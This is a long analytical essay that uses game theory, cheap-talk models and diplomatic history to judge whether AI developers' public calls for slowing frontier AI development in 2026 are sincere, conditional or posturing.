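Restraint is harder to justify when a developer has more rivals. Suppose it has four, each decides independently, and a single racer spoils the result for everyone else. Restraint is then worthwhile only if each rival is at least about 90% likely to hold back, which makes the chance that all four do so about two-thirds (0.9⁴). OpenAI described this uncertainty in November when it complained of making "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs" had comparable standards.

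The required probability depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If racing alongside the rival is worth *r* more than holding back alone, and the rest of the first game stays the same, the probability is *r*/(1 + *r*). It is two-thirds when *r* is 2, as above, and one-half when *r* is 1, and it approaches zero as *r* does. A developer that expected the race to end equally badly whoever led it would therefore have no reason to stay in. Amodei thinks it matters who leads. He argues that a careful company at the front reduces the total risk, partly by pulling others towards its practices, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic's continued building follows from those beliefs, so a critic has to dispute them.

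He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI similarly says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of the future. Taken at their word, both companies unconditionally intend to hold back in one extreme case. But each company would decide for itself whether that case had arisen.

The second game swaps the 4 and the 3, so a developer does best by racing while its rival restrains itself. Racing now gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is therefore the better choice however much the developer trusts its rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios compared the laboratories to. If both developers race, they get 2 each, but a rule binding both would give them 3 each. A developer can therefore consistently lobby for the rule and race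 until it takes effect.

The two games also need different remedies. In the first, evaluators might only need to assure each company that the others were holding back. In the second, the evaluators' reports would change nothing unless a penalty followed. A penalty worth more than 1 makes restraint the better choice when the rival also restrains itself, and one worth more than 2 makes restraint better whatever the rival does. Amodei's proposed law could work in both games, because an agency could block a model. OpenAI's shared standards, which have no verifier and no penalty, could work only in the first game, and only among companies that already trusted one another a good deal.

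A developer that is only posturing has a third set of preferences. It prefers the race to mutual restraint, perhaps because it expects to win. It also races, as does a company making a self-serving demand. A company is therefore about equally likely to have raced through 2026 whether its intent was conditional or it was only posturing, so its racing neither disproves nor supports conditional intent.

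This defence of the developers has a gap, because real companies choose repeatedly. They train new models every few months, and one of them can hold back briefly to see whether the others follow. In the first game, a developer that holds back alone for one round scores 2 less than if it had raced. If its rival then joins in, it gains 2 in every later round. Holding back is therefore worth trying if the chance that the rival follows is greater than one divided by the number of later rounds. With ten rounds to come, any chance above 10% is enough. A lead lost in one round may be gone for good, which would increase the loss, but a developer with conditional intent should still try small, visible first steps.

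Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit embedded evaluators and delayed some training in the autumn at a commercial cost. Musk and Hassabis offered nothing comparable when they endorsed the September essay. That difference is more useful evidence about conditional intent than the fact that all of them are still building AI.

### Why a promise proves little

In the first game, both developers want the same outcome and each is held back by doubt about the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained in 1990 why talking may not help. A developer that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races, so it has good reason to promise restraint in case the rival believes it. A developer that really means to restrain makes the same promise. The rival learns nothing from the promise, because it already knew that the other developer wanted it to restrain.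 Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, sum up the listener's likely reaction as "He would say that anyway".

Researchers tested the argument on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, some of whom announced their intentions before choosing. In a game with the structure Aumann described, players who had both promised to cooperate did so less than half the time. In a nearly identical game, a player who took the safe option earned the same whatever the other did, and so had no reason to mislead anyone. Players who had both promised to cooperate in that game did so more than 96% of the time.

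The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway, and *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) supported their suspicion. One of the games Charness ran in Barcelona was the first game above with payoffs of 90, 80, 70 and 50 pesetas, which become 4, 3, 2 and 0 after subtracting 50 and dividing by ten. Without messages, players made the cooperative choice 40% of the time. When one player in each pair could send a written message first, 112 of the 120 senders promised to cooperate, and 107 of those 112 did. In a prisoner's dilemma, most senders made the same promise, but only about one in ten kept it.

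In Charness's first game, 107 of the 109 senders who cooperated had promised to (98%), as had 5 of the 11 who didn't cooperate (45%). That gives a rough likelihood ratio of about 2.2, though it rests on only 11 senders who didn't cooperate. The rise from 40% also suggests that the promises did more to create cooperation than to reveal who had already intended it. When Charness made senders fix their choice before writing the message, their behaviour moved closer to what Aumann had predicted. A developer that has already ordered the chips for its next training run is more like those senders.

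Talk may also help when neither side knows how the other values the outcomes, which is surely the case among AI developers. According to *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020), Baliga and Sjöström showed in 2004 that communication in such stag hunts makes possible an equilibrium in which both players very probably cooperate. So Altman and Amodei could have some reason to rely on each other's promises. An outsider who can't tell which game they are playing has less reason to, because the same words that students usually honoured in one game were almost no guide to what they did in the other. A conditional promise is even easier to make, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls Anthropic's June version "a pledge that never has to be kept".

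### Critics who want more

Some critics don't question Amodei's motives but think he asks for far too little. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes ways to slow it, responded to his November essay a day later. In that response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports most of Amodei's proposed law, including the waiting period for new models. But the project estimates from its model that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. By the same model, the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay is two or three days, which Lifland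 thinks is slightly too low.

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

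Lifland, who has no frontier model to sell, would also have the United States resume building if China refused to stop. That makes it harder to dismiss conditional restraint as just a developer's excuse. Unlike Amodei, he would have the United States stop first and then see whether China followed.

Mowshowitz accepts that companies can make today's systems reasonably safe by working carefully, but he thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also says that Amodei has to believe careful work will be enough, because nothing else could justify building at the frontier to set an example there. A more troubling possibility than lying is that Amodei believes what he says but came to believe it because his company depends on it. Evidence of his sincerity would not rule that out. Anthropic claims that it has often given up revenue for its mission, and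 Mowshowitz finds that it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by events.

If these critics are right that the proposals would slow progress only a little, an outsider can learn less from a developer's support for them. A company gives up little by supporting a rule that delays it by two months. Its support would be decent evidence that it wants that rule, but much weaker evidence that it would accept the years of delay Lifland thinks necessary.

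### What each kind of developer would do

The table below shows what to expect from each kind of developer in three situations. In the first, a government or the other companies offer what the developer asked for, on terms that bind it too. In the second, the developer's rivals are already under an enforceable limit, and the developer can choose whether to follow it. In the third, nobody else acts, as in most of 2026.

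The second situation would expose a self-serving developer, which could take the lead while its rivals stopped. This test is fair only if the companies are playing the first game. In the second game, a developer that sincerely preferred a common rule to the race would also take the lead if the rule exempted it, so its conduct would not distinguish it from a self-serving one. A company can also fit more than one row, since it may want a rule for both safety and profit.

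| Kind of developer | If the demand is granted | If rivals are bound and it may choose | If nobody else moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty posture | Finds fault with the terms and tries to delay or weaken them | Races | Races and keeps asking |
| Self-serving demand | Supports it and presses for terms that cost rivals more | Races | Races and keeps asking |
| Conditional intent | Supports it and complies | Restrains itself in the first game; in the second, only if the rule binds it too | Races, perhaps after small steps to see whether others follow |
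| Unconditional intent | Complies, having already held back | Restrains itself | Restrains itself and accepts falling behind |

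## What statements can reveal when they cost nothing

Until a government or a rival puts a developer to one of those tests, outsiders have to judge it mostly by what it says. Statements can be informative even when the speaker gives up nothing by making them. A patient who tells a doctor where it hurts could easily lie, but the doctor believes him because both want the right treatment. If he wants somewhat stronger painkillers than she would choose, she can probably still believe him about whether the pain is severe or mild, but she can't trust his rating on a scale of one to ten.

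### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, formalized this intuition. In their model, a speaker knows something a listener doesn't and sends her a message, and she then takes an action that affects them both. In the standard example, the truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants her action to equal that number, while the speaker wants it to be higher by a fixed amount *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one he or she wanted. Both know *b*, but the listener can't check what the speaker tells her.

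Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the listener starts by believing exact numbers. A speaker who knows that the truth is 0.5 will say 0.6. The listener will expect this and subtract 0.1, so he will add 0.2, and before long exact numbers will mean nothing. But he can still credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". She will pick the middle of whichever range he names, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is 0.25, he wants her to pick 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15, so he honestly says "below". If the truth is 0.35, he wants her to pick 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65, so he honestly says "above".

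The dividing line *c* has to be the point at which he doesn't care which claim she believes. The action he wants there, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between her two responses, *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2:

*c* + *b* = (2*c* + 1)/4, so *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

When *b* is 0.1, the line is at 0.3. When *b* reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and nothing lies below it. At that value or higher, he would make the higher claim whatever the truth was, so she does best to ignore him.

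| Gap between their wishes (*b*) | Different claims he can credibly make | Share of her average squared error that his talk removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells her nothing | 0% |

The table applies when the speaker and listener settle on the most informative way of communicating available to them. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, in this case, the listener does better the more similar their preferences are. But the listener can always ignore the speaker, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful.

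For AI, let the truth be how dangerous the next models will be and the action be how strict the rules are. A developer knows more than the regulator because it has seen its own unreleased models. If Sacks is right that Anthropic wants rules stricter than the danger warrants, to burden newcomers, its *b* is positive. If that gap is 0.1, the regulator can infer from the company's warning of serious danger only that the danger is above 0.3, so her best estimate is 0.65. That is well below what the company might like her to believe, but above the 0.5 she would have guessed without the warning. A capture motive therefore makes the company's warnings less precise, but they become worthless only if the motive is strong enough.

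If the developer instead wants rules 0.1 laxer than the danger warrants, the dividing line is at 0.7, and an admission of serious danger should raise the regulator's estimate to 0.85. The same warning is therefore better evidence from a company that dislikes regulation. OpenAI spent 2025 resisting state rules, which would be a reason to take its later warnings seriously if its interests had stayed the same. The model assumes that the regulator knows which kind of company she is dealing with, but she may not. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation and ControlAI thinks it asks for too little, so they disagree about whether Anthropic's *b* is above or below zero.

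The model also suggests an innocent explanation for vagueness, which ControlAI treats as a sign of bad faith. A speaker with a known bias can't credibly be exact, however honest he is. The economist Jeremy Stein applied the model to the Federal Reserve in 1989 and found that its claims about future monetary policy could be credible but not completely precise. When OpenAI wrote that the world would perhaps need to pace AI "at some point in the future", it may have been about as exact as a company with its interests could credibly be. But this explanation only applies to claims about the size or timing of a risk. OpenAI could have named a verifier and a penalty for its shared limits without asking anyone to trust its private knowledge.

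Precise figures aren't necessarily more informative if nobody can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but not lie about it. Silence reveals much more under verifiable disclosure. Developers with good safety results publish them, so the regulator assumes that a silent developer has worse ones. That gives developers with middling results a reason to publish too, and eventually only those with the worst results have nothing to gain by publishing. Embedded evaluators could make this happen for some safety claims, provided that the developer can't choose which of the evaluators' findings are published.

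In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker reports what he knows, whereas a developer's demand is supposed to show what the developer wants. The same reasoning applies, because talk is informative when different kinds of speaker want different reactions from the listener. A developer that wants a law hopes Congress will believe its demand is sincere, while one that is only posturing hopes voters will believe this and Congress won't, although both audiences will read the same essay.

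### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked when a public statement is more truthful than a private one. Their speaker knows which of two things is true and talks to two listeners, who each then choose between two actions. Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is dangerous or manageable, and the listeners are a regulator and the company's investors. Let *v* be what the developer gains if the regulator believes the truth instead of the opposite, and *w* what it gains if the investors do. A negative value means the developer would prefer to mislead that audience.

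In private, the developer can speak credibly to the regulator only if *v* is at least zero both when the model is dangerous and when it is manageable. The same condition applies to *w* for the investors. In public, both audiences hear the same claim, so only the sum *v* + *w* has to be at least zero in both cases. The figures below are invented to show how the outcomes differ.

| What the developer faces | Gain from the truth if the model is dangerous (*v* + *w*) | Gain from the truth if it is manageable (*v* + *w*) | Credible in private with | Credible in public |
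|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator restricts dangerous models; investors pay for powerful ones | −2 + 3 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Neither | Yes |
| Developer wants suitable rules; danger slightly worries investors | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Regulator | Yes |
| Developer wants suitable rules; danger badly worries investors | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Regulator | No |
| Strict rules hurt its rivals; investors pay for powerful models | 2 + 3 = 5 | −1 − 2 = −3 | Neither | No |

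Farrell and Gibbons call the situation in the top row mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that always wants bond-raters to think it prosperous and its union to think it poor. Neither audience would believe what the firm said in private, but in public its incentives to overstate and understate its wealth may cancel out, making the statement credible. The same may happen when a warning that impresses investors also gives the government a reason to restrict the model.

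In the bottom row, nothing restrains the developer from exaggerating, because raising alarm benefits it with both audiences. This row applies if Sacks is right about regulatory capture and the marketing theory is also right. Which row a company is in therefore depends largely on whether it expects to suffer or benefit when the government believes it. The June export restrictions suggest that Anthropic could expect to suffer. They also suggest a distinction between warnings about a particular model and warnings about AI in general. When a developer says that its own unreleased model is dangerous, the government will most likely respond by restricting that model, which hurts the developer. A general warning is more likely to lead to rules for every developer, and those may well hurt its rivals more. An outsider should therefore trust the specific warning more.

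The third row shows how a second audience can make a speaker less truthful, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They suspect that people write less honest letters of recommendation when the subject will read them, and that treaty talks held entirely in public might contain "only vacuous posturing". A listed company has the same problem, since it can't warn the public about a model without also warning its shareholders. Anthropic still published its most detailed demand eleven days after its shares began trading, so it presumably didn't expect investors to punish it severely. Some of what Anthropic tells shareholders isn't cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons exclude a firm's reported profits from their theory because its tax bill depends directly on the figure it reports. A share prospectus is similar, because the law penalizes false statements in it.

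Sometimes a speaker does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom would leave if she knew the other would get it. If each thinks her chances are about even and cares enough about the promotion, both stay, so a boss who wants to keep both gives no hint of the choice. Both candidates are acting reasonably, since they know how little they have been told.

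AI developers are in a similar position with employees who want them to slow down and investors who want them to speed up. Each group may stay as long as it thinks it has a fair chance of getting its way. ControlAI complains that companies let every group believe the company shares its priorities. Under this model, that could last even if nobody is deceived. The model also suggests why an outsider can learn more from a detailed demand than from a general endorsement. After Amodei asked for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days between models, investors had less reason to hope he would never slow down.

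Farrell and Gibbons prove that, when there are only two possible truths, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private can be honest with both in public. McLean's master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008), allows three and finds cases in which private talk informs both listeners but public talk informs neither. A real developer might privately think a model harmless, risky or catastrophic, so the guarantee may not hold for it. The broader theory has some experimental support. In Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory study, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, speakers conveyed more in games where the theory allows honest talk than in games where it allows only meaningless talk. Adding a second listener also changed what the speaker communicated to the first.

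### Public and private messages between states

In the model in Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), a private threat that the receiver only partly believes can be as effective as a public threat that he fully believes. Scholars of diplomacy had long thought that a leader who meant a threat would make it in public, because voters would punish him for backing down, whereas he could retreat from a private threat unnoticed. Kurizaki observed that the leader who receives the threat has voters too, and can give way to a private threat without being humiliated at home.

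A simple calculation, much cruder than his model, shows how this could work. Suppose the threatened leader would lose 10 from war, 3 from conceding, and another 5 if he conceded in front of his own public. Conceding in public would lose him 8 in total, so he would do it only if he thought the threat was more than 80% likely to be real. In private, he would concede at anything above 30%. A private threat that he thinks is 40% likely to be real would therefore make him concede, just as a public one he is sure about would.

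AI companies also dislike appearing to give in. When Sacks publicly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, he made it more awkward for either company to do so, because it would have seemed to be obeying him. A developer that wanted a competitor to hold back might do better to ask privately, if its antitrust lawyers allowed it. A company that makes few public demands may therefore still be making private ones. A public demand also doesn't show that the company chose the method most likely to work.

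Public demands can also serve as bargaining tools. In *Pre-negotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modelled negotiators who promise their constituents a certain result before talks begin. If breaking the promise would hurt a negotiator at home, making it gives that negotiator leverage. Suppose two parties have 100 to divide and would normally split it evenly. If one vows to accept no less than 60, the other must choose between 40 and a probable breakdown, and may well take the 40. But if both make such vows, they have promised their supporters a total of 120 and can't both deliver. When backing down would hurt both about equally, each gains by making the vow whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason to negotiate in secret.

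In a later article, *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), the same two scholars show that public commitments can provide leverage even when each side already knows everything about the other and the commitment therefore reveals nothing. Anthropic might publicly ask for a wait of 60 to 90 days when it would be content with 45, because it expects Congress to bargain. The figure would then exaggerate the restriction Anthropic wants, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic wants none. Amodei has publicly called stopping AI development undesirable, and Representative Casar has publicly offered a permanent ban on superintelligence, so each would find it harder to compromise than if they had begun in private. How much harder is uncertain, because *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the usual assumption that leaders who compromise lose the respect of their constituents.

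A statement that takes nothing to make can also be informative because it may cause trouble for the speaker. Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat over one issue may damage the whole relationship between two states, so a state that doesn't care much about the issue has reason to keep quiet. By this reasoning, a developer that asks a hostile administration for strict regulation reveals more than one that asks when everyone in power supports regulation. Vance and Sacks both attacked the developers' requests in 2026, and a company that wanted only approval could have asked for something less provocative.

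### Evidence from the Berlin Crisis

These models disagree about whether public or private statements are more credible. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) tested the question on the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of West Berlin. They examined what changed the White House's opinion of Soviet resolve.

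Katagiri and Min photographed more than 18,000 declassified documents at the National Archives and the Eisenhower and Kennedy presidential libraries. State Department papers recorded what Soviet officials had said in private. Transcripts from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the American government, supplied the public statements. White House papers contained the assessments that Katagiri and Min were trying to explain. They used text analysis and machine learning to turn each collection into a weekly measure of how much resolve the documents expressed. They compiled a fourth measure, of costly Soviet actions, by hand from *The New York Times*.

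Actions influenced the White House far more than statements did, and private statements influenced it more than public ones. Min, in his summary of the work, says that most research on costly signals would have ranked public statements first and private statements last. He and Katagiri attribute the result to noise. Officials receive so many public statements, meant for so many audiences, that they can't keep up and often misread them. Private messages are rarer, more precise and meant for one reader. Min applies the same explanation to President Trump's threats against North Korea in 2017 and early 2018, which competed with calmer statements from his cabinet.

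AI developers' statements are noisy in much the same way. People read the July letter in conflicting ways, and Musk retreated from his September endorsement. Watching only what a company trains, and when, might reveal more about it than following its every statement.

The Berlin study shows that private statements were more persuasive than public ones, but not that they were more honest. It measures what the White House believed, and the White House could have been wrong. It also covers a single crisis between two enemies, whereas a developer and a regulator usually have some aims in common. The weekly figures can't completely separate cause from effect, since Soviet diplomats may have changed their private messages in response to American alarm. And if the software was less accurate on public statements than on private ones, the study would have understated the influence of the public ones.

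*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, reports a survey experiment whose results point the other way. American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in an imaginary crisis. Both public and private threats made them think it more likely, and public threats worked slightly better. The two results may be compatible. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varies several details of a scenario at once, so respondents had to weigh the threat against a few other facts. Katagiri and Min attribute the weakness of public words to a far larger stream of statements. Officials in Washington who hear from AI developers every week are probably more like the White House of 1961 than like the survey respondents.

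If the Berlin ranking holds for AI, outsiders should give most weight to what a developer does, then to its private messages to legislators, and then to its essays. But outsiders usually see private messages only after a leak, as with the draft bill that Anthropic was pitching to Congress before October. A company that expects its drafts to leak will write them with the public in mind, which gives them much the same defects as an essay.

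## What a demand reveals when refusal is expected

In 1859 Austria wanted neighbouring Piedmont, which was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, to demobilize its army. Other powers suggested that Austria pull its own troops back from the border in return. Piedmont was much more likely to accept this compromise, but Austria privately rejected it, and the British ambassador concluded that there was "not the smallest hope" of Austria compromising. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013), Trager argues that such inferences are often rational. By insisting on more, Austria gave up a deal it could probably have had, and a government that would have been content with that deal had little reason to do so.

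The same reasoning might apply to AI developers. A company that asks for a legal limit on the speed of AI development, when it could more easily have got a reporting rule, seems to care about the limit. But this inference holds only if the company would lose something from a refusal, and critics suspect that some developers would prefer one.

### Why asking for more can be informative

In Trager's model, one state makes a demand, the other responds with a small, medium or large concession, and the first then decides whether to fight. Neither knows how little the other would accept. A state that would settle for the medium concession asks for it. So does a state that would never fight, because asking for more might get it nothing. Only a state that would rather fight than take the medium concession asks for the large one, so the other side can be certain that a state making that demand would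 fight if offered less.

Asking for the medium concession makes a state look weaker, because the other side then thinks the state is more likely to accept even less. States still ask for it to improve their chances of getting something.

Trager developed the argument in *The Scope of Demands*, a chapter of his 2017 book on diplomacy. The argument holds only if both sides gain from a settlement and a larger demand is less likely to succeed even when the other side believes it. It fails if the other side will probably give in to anything, because everyone then asks for the maximum. It also fails if the other side will probably refuse even a moderate request, because asking for less then gains nothing.

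Trager also collected the conclusions about security that British officials drew from private diplomacy between 1855 and 1914. Almost 5% of these conclusions rested on the observation that a state was risking agreement by demanding so much. The share is small, but it shows that experienced diplomats did make this inference.

Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) argues that a statement is informative if it may damage a relationship, and this applies to demands of any size. His example is from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality. The reply was private and Germany moved no troops, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

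The 2010 model also shows that a very determined state may keep quiet about its resolve so that its opponent doesn't prepare. A developer that badly wanted a law might likewise work for it quietly, to avoid alerting the companies that would lobby against it. A developer's silence is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of indifference than it first appears.

### A developer that hopes for refusal

Suppose a government would grant a small demand with probability 0.8 and a large one with probability 0.3. Three developers are deciding which to make. A moderate developer would be nearly as happy with the small measure as with the large one. A strict developer cares mainly about the large one. A posturing developer gains only if the government refuses, perhaps because it can then tell the public that it tried.

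| Developer | Value of small measure | Value of large measure | Value of refusal | Expected value of asking for the small one | Expected value of asking for the large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Posturing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The moderate developer asks for the small measure and the strict developer asks for the large one, as Trager's argument predicts. But the posturing developer also asks for the large one. In Trager's model, every state would rather have its full demand met than fight, so no state hopes for refusal. If a developer might hope for refusal, a large demand shows only that the developer isn't moderate. The demand is evidence of resolve only if refusal would hurt the developer making it.

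A large demand can even make a developer look less sincere. Suppose an outsider initially considers the three types equally likely, so there is a two-thirds chance that the developer wants its demand granted. That chance falls to one-half after a large demand, which only the strict and posturing types would make, and rises to 100% after a small one. A posturing developer might therefore make a small demand to seem sincere, but it would then run an 80% risk of having the demand granted.

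One of Trager's own examples shows the difficulty. In February 1991 the United States told Iraq to leave Kuwait within seven days. Iraq had offered to leave in 21, which would have given its army time to take its equipment. Trager takes the American insistence on seven days as a sign of how much the shorter timetable mattered. But he also notes that Washington by then wanted to weaken the Iraqi army, and a government with that aim might have preferred a refusal so that it could attack. Iraq would have received the same demand in either case. The difference hardly mattered to Iraq, which only needed to know whether the Americans would fight, but someone judging whether the demand was sincere would need to know whether Washington wanted it accepted.

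### Four demands from diplomatic history

Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914 is a well-documented example of a demand meant to be refused. Nine days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the empire's ministers met in Vienna. According to the minutes, all but the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, wanted demands so far-reaching that Serbia would almost certainly reject them, which would open the way to war. The ultimatum of 23 July gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. One of its ten demands was that Austrian officials take part in Serbia's inquiry into the plot.

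Serbia accepted most of the demands, many of them with reservations, and refused that one. The Austrian envoy broke off relations and left Belgrade within the hour, too soon for anyone in Vienna to have studied the reply. Historians disagree about how much Serbia conceded. Kaiser Wilhelm II thought the reply removed every reason for war, while Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that it was a skilfully worded rejection on most points. Either way, a government that wanted its terms met would at least have tried to find out what the reservations meant.

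The motive behind the Baruch Plan of 1946 is much less clear. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, had added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official who had helped prepare the original proposal, thought this addition would almost certainly wreck any chance of Soviet agreement. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before setting up controls, which the Americans were equally unlikely to accept.

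In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), the political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee described how each side in disarmament talks combined popular proposals with a "joker", a clause the other side could not accept. The other side then had to refuse the whole package and looked like an enemy of disarmament.

It is disputed whether Baruch intended his clause as a joker. He argued that an agreement without punishments would be worthless, and a sincere person who distrusted Stalin might well have thought so. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither country was prepared to take the risks that the other required. The clause that the other side hates most may also be the one that makes an agreement work, so an outsider can't tell from that reaction alone whether the clause is a joker. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan, so nobody found out what the Americans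 would have done if it had.

In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of what the West had been asking for. At talks in London it agreed to Western ceilings on troop numbers, followed much of a British and French timetable, and offered international inspection posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it looked too good to be true. The Western governments asked for a recess. In September the American negotiator, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on all his country's earlier proposals, meaning the United States no longer stood by them.

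The British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker thought that the West had thrown away a real opportunity, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1990 that the Soviet concessions were serious. Others point out that the offer came days after West Germany joined NATO and included the removal of foreign bases, which would have suited Moscow. The Americans also had a respectable reason to retreat, since both sides admitted that inspectors could no longer be sure of finding hidden nuclear weapons. But the West had kept making its proposals for years as this problem grew, so the problem doesn't fully explain why Washington withdrew them only after Moscow had accepted so much.

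In November 1981, President Reagan proposed the "zero option," under which the United States would cancel its planned deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought it absurd to expect Moscow to give up existing missiles in return for ones the United States had not yet deployed. In *Deadly Gambits* (1984), the journalist Strobe Talbott portrayed the Pentagon officials behind the offer, led by Richard Perle, as untroubled that Moscow would probably refuse, because a refusal would clear the way for deployment. The Soviet Union did refuse, and walked out of the talks in 1983 when the American missiles began to arrive.

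In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, as Reagan had proposed in 1981, and shorter-range ones too. Reagan signed the treaty that December, although NATO's recently retired commander, Bernard Rogers, opposed it. This doesn't prove that everyone in Washington had meant the 1981 offer. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons and probably did mean it, but some of his officials probably didn't, and the American government had changed by 1987. Still, a demand can bind the people who made it, even if some of them expected it to fail. After publicly asking for zero for six years, Reagan would have found it hard to refuse when Gorbachev offered it.

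### Granting a demand to test it

These cases suggest testing a demand by granting all or part of it and seeing what the developer does. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be strict or posturing. Suppose also that 90% of strict developers would support a law granting their demand, as would 20% of posturing ones, which might feel bound by their earlier statements. If the developer supports the law, the outsider should become 82% confident that it wanted the law. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall to 11%. These percentages are invented, but no speech by the developer is likely to change an outsider's view as much.

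Few governments will pass a law just to test a company's sincerity, so in practice the test will often be to grant part of the demand. Even a strict developer won't be satisfied with that, since in the example above it values the small measure at only 0.2. But that is still more than nothing, so it should accept the measure and keep asking for the rest. A posturing developer loses by accepting, so it would find a reason to decline. Both may complain that the offer "doesn't go far enough," so the way to tell them apart is whether the developer helps put the smaller measure into effect.

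An exception applies when part of a demand is worthless or harmful without the rest. A developer that asked for limits on everyone could honestly reject limits that applied only to itself. An outsider can check whether such an objection already applied when the developer made the demand. If it did, the developer should have mentioned it then.

Changes in a demand as agreement gets closer can also help reveal intent. A developer that wants a law will usually drop the clauses that threaten its passage. One that benefits from refusal has to add conditions or find new problems, because each concession by the other side makes its demand more likely to succeed. These changes are visible before any final vote, so observers don't need to wait for a complete acceptance that may never come.

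Whoever accepts the demand has to mean it, though. Some Western officials suspected that the Soviet offer of 1955 was itself a bluff, and that Moscow expected the West to retreat. An acceptance is a better test when it includes a date, a text and a way to verify compliance, because the developer then can't dismiss it as insincere.

### Pledges to slow down if every rival does

A developer that promises to slow down only if every rival does the same is also demanding that its rivals slow down. If it expects at least one of them to refuse, its promise is a rejectable demand, meaning one whose maker expects it to be refused. Tech Trenches assumes that Anthropic's June pledge is such a demand when it complains that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge.

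The arithmetic partly supports that assumption. Suppose a developer has eight serious rivals and each is 80% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that all eight agree is only 17%, so the developer could make the promise with little risk of having to keep it, even if most of the industry favoured restraint. If it required at least six of the eight instead, the chance would rise to 80%. Loosening the condition when it is safe to do so is therefore one sign of sincerity. But if a single rival that kept racing would spoil the outcome for everyone, an honest developer would also have to insist on all eight.

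Google, for one, did not appear to be slowing. The *Financial Times* reported on 29 November, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), that Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly credited recursive self-improvement for the faster release of Gemini models. A developer that had promised to slow only if everyone else did could have cited Google as its reason not to.

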